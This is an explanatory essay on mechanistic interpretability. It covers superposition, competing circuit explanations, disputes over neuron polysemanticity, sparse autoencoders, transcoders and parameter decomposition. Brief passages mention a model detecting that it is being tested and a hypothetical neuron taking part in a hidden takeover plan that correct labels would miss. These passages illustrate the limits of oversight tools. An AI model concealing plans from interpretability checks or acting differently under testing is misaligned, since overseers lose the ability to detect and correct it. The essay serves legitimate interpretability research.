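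Some tasks can be reduced to a short list of rules. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go seems to have no such list. People have long tried to distil the game into books, largely without success, and however many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still matter. Much everyday knowledge also doesn't follow from anything simpler. No principle would let anyone work out that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them. A network that can reproduce such facts must have stored them. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that most of the information in a capable network comes from the world and can't be compressed.

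They also consider whether a rougher summary might work, as temperature and pressure describe a gas without listing its atoms. They think this fails for brains because gas atoms are interchangeable, but each brain cell may be unique. For networks, they note that heavily compressed versions tend to perform worse, and that engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 weights. They advise researchers to study how a network learns instead of what it has learned, though they accept that someone may eventually understand a trained network.

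The argument is convincing about length, but a long description can still be orderly. A telephone directory with a million random ten-digit numbers contains about 33 million bits of information, and nobody can shorten it. Yet anyone who knows that the names are in alphabetical order can find a number and correct it, knowing that the other 999,999 will not change.

Now suppose the printer publishes running totals instead, so that the entries 5, 3, 4 appear as 5, 8, 12. The directory holds the same information, but a reader needs two entries to recover one number. Correcting the 3 to a 6 changes that total and every later one, giving 5, 11, 15. The two directories are equally hard to compress, but only the original is easy to use. Lillicrap and Kording's argument doesn't show which of them a trained network resembles.

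They suggest dividing a theory of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data, and hope the way the brain converts one of these into computation may be understandable. A trained network might allow a similar division, with a short account of how it stores and retrieves facts and a very long list of those facts. Someone checking how a model handles customer records could then look up the relevant entries and ignore the ones about balloons.

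Incompressible facts can't be the whole problem. ARC still can't explain its 432-weight network for finding the second-largest number in a list, even though the task takes one sentence to describe and requires no knowledge of the world.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

If networks don't have natural parts, two careful researchers could explain the same network differently, and both explanations could pass the field's tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether this happens by training networks small enough for a computer to go through every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections in total.

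Researchers tried both of the usual ways to explain a network on a single example. One starts from the network by looking for a circuit that gives the right answers when everything else is switched off, then assigning each neuron in it a logical role, such as AND or OR. This method found 85 different circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 complete explanations.

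The other way is to start from an algorithm for XOR and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. A researcher tests a match by swapping activations between inputs and checking that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Here, 159 different matches passed this test perfectly without using more neurons than necessary. Larger networks had more explanations, and a test on handwritten digits found 3,209 circuits.

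Méloux and colleagues conclude that the field's current criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but they leave open whether that is a problem. Researchers could accept any explanation that makes correct predictions and helps people control the network, or they could demand stricter tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, uses an even smaller example to show what stricter tests can do. An input X is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B both copy it, and the output is A OR B. Either neuron gives the right output when the other is switched off. The explanations "A does it" and "B does it" are therefore equally accurate and equally simple, so we cannot choose between them by preferring the simpler one. Both are also misleading, because an engineer who believed that A does it would expect switching off A to stop the output, but B would still produce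 it.

Further experiments settle which explanation is right. If a researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, which rules out the claim that only B matters. Forcing B to 1 rules out the claim that only A matters. The only remaining explanation is that either neuron is enough. Some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found may therefore reflect weak tests. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) also finds a weakness in the standard test of a circuit, which replaces the activity outside the circuit and checks whether the output is preserved. The paper constructs pairs of equally large circuits in which the one that reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well scores better on this test.

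Different circuits may also be different descriptions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. Every circuit was for continuing a sequence by copying from earlier in the text, but some texts used common words and others rare ones. Circuits found with one kind of word also worked on the others, although their connections differed and at first seemed specialised for common or rare words. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small networks to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

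*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a less reassuring result for GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of analysis settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits had only 4% of their connections in common. The most common result placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones. The circuits didn't seem to be interchangeable either, since they scored 0.015 on a measure of whether they functioned alike, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did contain some information, because circuits of the same size agreed with each other more often than random ones did.

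Both findings could be correct. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method and varied the text, whereas Mahale mainly varied the method, so the disagreement in GPT-2 may come from the analysts' choices more than from the model. Mahale studied a single model and task, and Bayat Makou and colleagues studied simple copying plus a smaller check on grammar, so we can infer little about the largest models from either result. Researchers also need to define when two explanations are the same in order to compare them properly. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose conditions based on how similar the models' internal representations are in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*.

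## Does each neuron have one meaning?

Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's natural parts, because each one still responds to the same inputs after reordering or rescaling the neurons changes the weight file. If each had a single meaning, a researcher could label them one at a time, much as a programmer names routines. Many researchers abandoned the idea that each neuron has one meaning in the early 2020s, and since October 2026 they have been arguing about whether they gave up too soon.

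The best-known evidence that a neuron can have more than one meaning comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google released in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described one of its neurons in a 2020 paper, *Zoom In*. The neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, as Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* recounts. Neurons that respond to several things that seem unrelated to people are called polysemantic. They make circuits hard to trace, because a connection from this neuron to a later one could carry information about cats, cars or both. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes polysemantic neurons as a roadblock for the original project of reverse-engineering the network neuron by neuron.

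### Five features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied this with a small network that squeezes a list of features, x, into fewer numbers and then tries to recover the list:

x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W gives each feature a direction and squeezes the original list into fewer numbers. Its transpose Wᵀ turns these back into one number per feature, b is a list of constants, and x' is the recovered list.

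Suppose a network has to represent five features (cat, car, dog, tree and boat), each either 1 or 0, with only two neurons. Each feature gets a direction, which we can draw as an arrow on a flat page. At most two of the five arrows can be at right angles to each other. To treat the features equally, we can space the arrows evenly, 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is about 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for arrows two places apart.

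If only "cat" is on, WᵀWx gives 1 for cat, 0.31 for its neighbours car and boat, and −0.81 for dog and tree. Setting every constant in b to −0.31 cancels the two false signals, and the ReLU removes the negative numbers. The output is 0.69 for cat and 0 for everything else. (Making the arrows about 20% longer and adjusting the constant would bring the 0.69 up to 1.)

| Features on | WᵀWx (cat, car, dog, tree, boat) | Output |
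|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Cat and car | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Cat and dog | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the network receives a cat and a dog and outputs a car. Astral Codex Ten gives a similar example, in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple".

How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is on 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on in about one input in 1,000. The network makes an occasional mistake in exchange for storing three extra features. If each is on half the time, two or more are on in 81% of inputs, and the arrangement is useless. Elhage and colleagues found that the networks they trained stored only the most important features when features were common, and packed in extra ones when features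 were rare.

Both neurons in the example are polysemantic. If the cat arrow points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron gets 1 from cat, 0.31 from car or boat, and −0.81 from dog or tree. Turning all five arrows by the same angle would change these numbers without changing the network's output, so the mixture in each neuron is arbitrary. Researchers who believed that real networks work this way had little reason to label neurons, so they trained second networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the features.

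The toy model shows that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, but not that it produced the one in InceptionV1. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. The simplest needs only two features and two neurons. If the features' directions are at right angles to each other but diagonal to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though their directions don't overlap.

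### Connections that nobody needed

Superposition would also make the weights misleading. In the example, WᵀW is a table of 25 numbers, one for each connection from an input feature to an output feature. The network only has to copy each feature, which takes the five connections from a feature to itself. The other 20 entries, ten of 0.31 and ten of −0.81, exist because five arrows on a page can't all be at right angles to each other. In 2025, researchers writing for Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability site, called such by-products interference weights.

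Someone who read the table without knowing this would conclude that the network has learned to treat a cat as evidence for cars and boats and against dogs and trees. The arithmetic is right, but the network has learned no such thing. The size of an entry doesn't show whether it is useful, since −0.81 is almost as large in magnitude as the useful 1. A similar network with 1,000 features would have a table of a million entries, of which only 1,000 would be useful.

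Researchers can't ignore the interference weights, either. These weights have almost no effect when features appear one at a time, but they make the network detect a car when a cat and a dog appear together. An explanation that left them out would be accurate except on unusual inputs like this one.

### The cat-and-car neuron, reread

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence for superposition. He went back to the images that activated the cat-and-car neuron and looked for one thing they had in common. He concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car.

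People can find something in common between almost any two objects, so a description invented after the fact is weak evidence until it fits new cases. The V-shape description fits new cases fairly well. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Because it responds to both, someone who wants to know whether the network has detected a cat still needs to look at other neurons.

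*Zoom In* gave the original example of superposition as a circuit, in which a car feature seemed to be spread over several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, and that he knows of no other published circuit in which later neurons recover a feature spread out in this way.

Cammarata's most interesting evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but added architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the last layer then became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had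 separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were at work, we would expect the smaller networks to pack unrelated things together, but he found that they didn't. These results undermine the most famous example of superposition, but they come from one family of image networks, and they don't alter Elhage and colleagues' result that training can produce superposition in a toy network.

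Cammarata proposes an explanation, recursive generalisation, for neurons that still seem to mix meanings. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call them unrelated, but each step follows from the one before. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes the essay's description of another neuron, which responded mostly to "pr" but also to some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

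The web addresses contained the same thing in another form, so that neuron has one meaning, which the observer had missed. The other case is different because, although "Iy" and "do it yourself" have a common history, anyone who sees the neuron fire still has to work out which of them is in the text. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to the essay on roughly these grounds. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

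### What the percentages count

The definition matters because the essay's most widely repeated claims are percentages. GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started judged about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. According to Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

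A sample of 500 is big enough, since chance alone would shift the result by only about four percentage points. But the two figures measure different things. In the 2023 project, a language model read text that activated a neuron and wrote a short description of the neuron. A model then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation at each word, and the score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations. The new audit checks whether a neuron has one main job. A neuron with one clear job would fail the 2023 test if its description was poor. A neuron with one main job and several lesser ones could pass the new test, although no short description would predict all its activity.

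Some of the increase probably reflects better tools. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of those cases, it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which wasn't apparent because the tool showed only the preceding words.

The 90% figure comes from a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Neurons in many recent language models multiply two weighted sums, so their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata calls each side a pole. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting by pole is reasonable because later layers can respond differently to positive and negative values, but it raises the percentage.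 If every neuron had one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative, 100% of poles but 0% of neurons would have a single job.

The 1.7%, 70% and 90% figures therefore don't form a single trend. Thezvi, who is enthusiastic about the work, also says it didn't show a like-for-like rise from 1.7% to 90%.

Cammarata makes several of these reservations himself. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. He also says that the share of single-job neurons depends on where the auditor sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, so an auditor who includes weak activations may find several jobs instead of one. Cammarata would rather not have a single score, but early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

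### The technical paper and the first outside tests

Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It covers a third model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it isn't a direct check of the 90% figure. Like Mistral's Large 4, this model consists largely of experts and uses only a few of them at a time.

They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each piece of text the model processed, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts. This increased the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, by only 2.9%. Someone explaining one step could therefore start with a fairly small share of the neurons. The surviving neurons were different each time, so the model couldn't necessarily do without 92% of its neurons altogether.

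They next sorted each neuron's activity by its role in the network, tracing which earlier parts drive the neuron and how later parts use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role far more important than the others. The paper accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the team checked whether the descriptions could predict anything:

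- A judge model used a description to tell whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from its description. Substituting these for the real activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.
- A model wrote new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

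These are better tests than asking whether a description sounds right. The first is the easiest, because even a vague description of a neuron for Colorado would distinguish a passage about Denver from a random one. The 73% is more impressive, but applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that these have most of the influence on the model's output and are also the easiest to describe, which is encouraging for explaining typical behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to both Goodfire pieces, testingthewaters (2026) notes that one purpose of the field is to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has seen. A small average loss on ordinary text can't show whether weak activations matter in such situations.

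inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test on 23 openly available models. Instead of fixing the share of neurons, the study fixed the increase in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

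The study also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The study is a first post from a group that has invited Goodfire to correct it, but it covers many more models than Goodfire's own paper. The group has promised a separate study of the 90% claim. For now, the only evidence for that claim is Goodfire's own preliminary audits.

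Other research supports the general idea more than the particular percentage. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. In a task that went from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons represented individual steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

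Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, fires for questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", so its effect is the same even though the unrelated topics make it look polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That isn't a replication of the 90% audit, because a neuron could add one concept at a time and still have different jobs on different occasions.

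Second networks may still be useful, however. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which imitate a layer of neurons using a large set of learned features. Some of those features were copies of individual neurons. The others varied between training runs, which is a reason to distrust them, but they also represented many interpretable concepts that individual neurons did not.

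### What a full set of labels would leave out

Some critics accept much of this but think it changes little. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" seems too harsh after the November paper, which tested its descriptions in several ways, but his point about the underlying problems is harder to dismiss.

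According to the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. This can be true even if 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because a label describes a neuron's role but not the computation that connects it to the other neurons. ARC's researchers had labels for five of the 16 neurons in their 432-weight network and still could not explain its accuracy.

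Cammarata expects the connections to become easier to interpret as the labels accumulate, as in a crossword, where every answer restricts the ones that cross it. He argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the part that matters most. A researcher who looks for "deception" directly may find one blurred concept where the network has many small ones. He says this might be most of what the field needs, but calls that idea highly speculative. His argument would be much stronger if someone used the labels to predict how a model behaves in an untested situation.

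Nanda told reporters that the work was interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His main concern, reported by Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to show that they understand all of it. The newspaper's deliberately silly example is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world, but only when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Correct labels for both neurons would not reveal the plan. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token form about 41 billion pairs, and far more groups of three.

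## What can current tools recover from a language model?

Labels for single neurons don't explain how the neurons work together, so researchers have built tools that look for larger structures. Some train a second network to describe a language model's activations, and others split the model's weights into pieces. The tools that read activations already work on commercial models, but the mechanisms they find may belong to the second network instead of the model. The tools that split weights describe the model more directly, but the largest language model that researchers have split completely appears to be GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights.

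### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations from one place in a model and tries to rewrite them as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. If a is the list of activations for one word, the autoencoder computes:

f = ReLU(W_e a + b_e)

â = W_d f + b_d

The list f has one number for each dictionary entry, showing how strongly that entry is active. Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one entry, and â is the reconstruction of the original activations. Training adjusts W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d over millions of words to make this total as small as possible:

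loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rewritten ones. The second part is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the dictionary entries. The number λ sets how much error to accept in exchange for a shorter description.

The earlier example of five features in two neurons shows why the penalty is necessary. A cat gives the activations (1, 0). An autoencoder with the five directions as its dictionary could reconstruct these exactly as either 1 × cat or 1.62 × car + 1.62 × boat. The penalty is λ for the first description and 3.24λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is correct.

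The same penalty can also be lower for a wrong description than for the true one. A cat and a dog together give cat + dog = (0.19, 0.59), which also equals 0.62 × car. The penalty is 2λ for the true description and only 0.62λ for the false one. An autoencoder that reported a car would have no reconstruction error, so nobody could detect the mistake from that error.

Many recent versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active entries. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries with 64 times as many entries as there were activations and allowed 32 active entries per token. The result is a set of directions, each with a collection of passages that activate it. A dictionary usually has tens of thousands of entries, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers ask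 a language model to read the passages and write the labels.

### A check with untrained networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether the usual scores for these labels would fall if the network had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 randomly chosen entries from each autoencoder. To score a label, the researchers showed a language model passages with words marked and asked which markings fitted the label.

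In many settings, the labels for random networks scored about as well as the labels for trained ones. The gap was clearer in the smallest Pythia model than in the larger ones. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. As a control, the team fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, and the labels then did little better than guessing. The scores therefore drop when there is no structure to find, but they don't reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones.

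A network with random weights still turns the word "river" into much the same numbers whenever it appears. An autoencoder can find those numbers, and "fires on the word river" is then a correct label for the entry. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random networks tended to fire on one or a few words. In trained models, entries from later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract things.

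So the dictionaries differed, but the usual scores didn't reflect it. A label can score highly by describing when an entry fires, even if the entry doesn't correspond to anything the model learned. The problem may be worse for language than for other data, since Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

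### From features to a graph

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a model but not how the model got there. A transcoder tries to fill this gap by imitating a layer of neurons. It takes the layer's input, x, and predicts the layer's output as a sum of a few dictionary entries:

loss = ‖layer(x) − (f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …)‖² + sparsity penalty

Here fᵢ(x) is the activity of entry i and dᵢ is the direction that entry adds to the output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each entry can also add to the outputs of later layers. After replacing the layers of neurons with transcoders, a researcher can trace how the entries affect one another.

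The result is an attribution graph, a map of the computation for a single prompt. Each point is an active entry, and each line shows how much one entry contributed to another. Suppose an entry for French words has an activity of 3, and each extra unit of activity raises a later entry for "the next word is French" by 0.5. The line between them has a strength of 3 × 0.5, or 1.5.

Anthropic published this method in March 2025 and used it to study its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison (2025) highlights, among other findings, that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. We would expect much less overlap if the model had learned each language separately.

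Anthropic's researchers wrote that the examples they chose to publish were successes, and that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is a real achievement for a commercial model, but someone who connects a model to a database cannot restrict it to the prompts that produce a clear graph.

Even a clear graph may misdescribe the model, because a transcoder is a different network from the layer it imitates. It usually has many more units, and it can compute a similar output in a different way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this makes it hard to relate what we learn from a transcoder to the model's actual weights. Someone editing the model would not know which weights to change, and predictions about its behaviour on new kinds of text could fail because the transcoder might no longer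 match the layer.

Dictionary size causes a related problem, which researchers call feature splitting. A transcoder with more entries tends to replace a broad entry with several narrower ones. In the extreme case, it could memorise its training data by having a separate entry for every example. Researchers choose the number of entries, so the number of features a transcoder finds partly reflects that choice.

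The lines in a graph can also mislead. They often show how much a small change in one entry would affect another, which doesn't reliably predict the effect of a large change when part of the network has reached its limit. For example, if an attention head already gives 99.9% of its attention to one word, slightly strengthening the signal for that word would make almost no difference, so the graph would show a weak line. But removing the signal could redirect the head's attention completely.

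### Giving up on a complete explanation

By late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, one of the best known in the field, had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's shift over the previous year to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team now works directly on problems it considers critical to making advanced AI go well, and measures its progress on tasks that stand in for those problems.

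It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model a question, reading its chain of thought, training a simple classifier on its activations (probing) or adding a chosen direction to its activations (steering). Under this advice, researchers design something more complicated only when these fail.

Nanda, the team's leader, gave a practical reason for the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). When Anthropic studied whether a Claude Sonnet model could tell that it was in a test, simple steering worked better than more complex methods. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes a broader reason he gave earlier, that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he doesn't see a realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda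 in July 2025, describes the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other safety techniques to fill the gaps.

Critics worry about what this approach will miss. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability research takes extra resources, so if it has to compete on every task with methods that ignore the model's internals, only work that scores well will survive, even if it explains little. A reader who replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a similar point, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that a funder who demanded a ten-year plan might have rejected them both.

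These objections are good reasons for some researchers to continue the ambitious work, but they don't show that it will succeed. The DeepMind team's approach is also sensible for a specific problem that a researcher can test. It is less helpful to someone who needs to know that a model will never take a particular harmful action, because success on a stand-in task shows only that the method works on that task. Neither Nanda nor his critics claim that anyone can give such a guarantee today.

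### Splitting the weights

Researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere have kept the ambitious aim but now take apart the weights themselves. Their approach, parameter decomposition, splits the weights into pieces, only a few of which should be necessary for any one input. Any combination of these pieces is still a set of weights for the original network, whereas a transcoder replaces a layer with a new component.

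The version that Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in April 2026 is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces, plus a remainder:

W = U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each V is the direction that a piece reads, each U is the direction it writes, and Δ is what the pieces leave out. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate features that overlap. As with the matrix (2 1; 1 2), many sums add up to the same matrix, and VPD has to select one.

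It does so with the help of a second network, which looks at the model's activations and gives every piece a score g between 0 and 1 for each token. A score of 1 means that the piece is necessary for the output, and a score of 0 means that it should be possible to remove it. The method then multiplies each piece by a number m, anywhere from g to 1, and runs the model with the altered weights:

W′ = m₁U₁V₁ᵀ + m₂U₂V₂ᵀ + m₃U₃V₃ᵀ + … + m_ΔΔ

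A piece with a score of 1 has to stay as it is, while a piece with a score of 0 can be present, absent or anything in between. The remainder always has a score of 0. Training adjusts the pieces and the scores together so that:

- the remainder is small, so the pieces nearly add up to the original weights
- few pieces are necessary for any one token
- each piece is necessary as seldom as possible, which discourages pieces that combine unrelated jobs
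- the model's output stays the same when m takes random values
- the output also stays the same when a search picks the values of m that do the most damage

The last requirement is the main new one. To see why it helps, suppose someone splits a single weight of 1 into pieces of 1, 5 and −5. The pieces still add up to 1, and removing the 5 and the −5 together changes nothing, so both would look unnecessary in a simple test. But removing only the 5 changes the weight to −4, and removing only the −5 changes it to 6. A search for harmful combinations would immediately find these cases, and training would have to give the two extra pieces high scores or get rid of them.

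Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more serious way to cheat. For each training example, someone could invent a piece that produces the right output for that example alone, then add one last piece to make the total match the weights. Each input would then need only one piece to get a perfect output. But the pieces would be a list of memorised answers, which someone could make without looking inside the model. VPD rules this out because leaving the pieces for other examples switched on would ruin the output.

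The same requirement should let researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces explains the output for one input and another set explains the output for a second, the two sets together should still give the right output for both. Researchers could then start with single prompts and build towards an account of everything the model does.

The method grew out of work on much smaller problems. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) used only random removals and tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered those mechanisms, which is important evidence because no one knows a language model's mechanisms well enough to check the results there in the same way.

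In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) then tried the method on GPT-2 small with only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two pieces made the model much less likely to name the right sport. It could still name Tiger Woods as golf's most famous athlete, so the pieces seem to have held the link from player to sport but not from sport to player.

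### What came out of a 67-million-weight model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a language model they had trained, with four layers and 67 million weights. They left out the tables that convert words to and from activations, and split the other 24 matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000. On average, 205 of them were necessary for each token.

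To find out how much of the model these pieces capture, the team removed various parts of the model and measured its loss in predicting the next word. They also worked out at what point in its training the original model had the same loss.

| What the model runs on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
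| Unnecessary pieces reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training. The pieces that count as necessary therefore leave out much of the later improvement. The only comparable figure the team could find was for a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, which recovered 10% after replacing just one layer, though the two models may be too different for a fair comparison.

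Deliberate removals did much more damage. The team measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models' next-word probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after a 20-step search for the most harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces to remove. After 160 steps it was 25, so the altered model gave almost no probability to words the original rated as likely. The team states that the decomposition is not robust to a search of that length.

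Bushnaq and colleagues don't think that complete robustness is the right goal, because a long enough search can combine many tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one. The same problem made the short proofs in *Compact Proofs* weak. But Bushnaq and colleagues have not settled how much robustness is enough, and until someone does, it is hard to say what "unnecessary" means in practice.

The comparison with transcoders was encouraging for VPD but not decisive. With each method's usual training, VPD reproduced the model's behaviour better for a given number of active parts. However, VPD is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match each layer's output. When the team gave the methods the same goals, VPD no longer had a clear lead, though it held up better than the transcoders when the test measured something other than the training goal.

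VPD has a firmer advantage on feature splitting. The team varied the number of available pieces eightfold, and VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them each time, by that experiment's count. The transcoders used nearly all the entries they had. This suggests that the number of pieces VPD uses depends more on the model than on the researcher's choice.

The pieces also span the model's architectural components. In the second attention layer, for example, one pair of pieces directs attention to recent words through several heads at once. Removing the piece that produces queries sharply reduced this attention, while removing most other query pieces hardly affected it.

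### How the model closes a bracket

One behaviour the team traced is closing an angle bracket. Given "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to ">" as the next token. To get this right, it has to carry information about the opening bracket across three tokens.

The computation runs roughly as follows:

- The second layer's attention copies information from "<" to "v". Part of this is a general habit of looking at recent tokens, and part is specific to punctuation and formatting.
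- That information helps to trigger a query in the third layer's attention, which looks for an opening bracket or similar mark and copies more details about it.
- Pieces in the third and fourth layers' neurons then raise the probability of ">" in particular.

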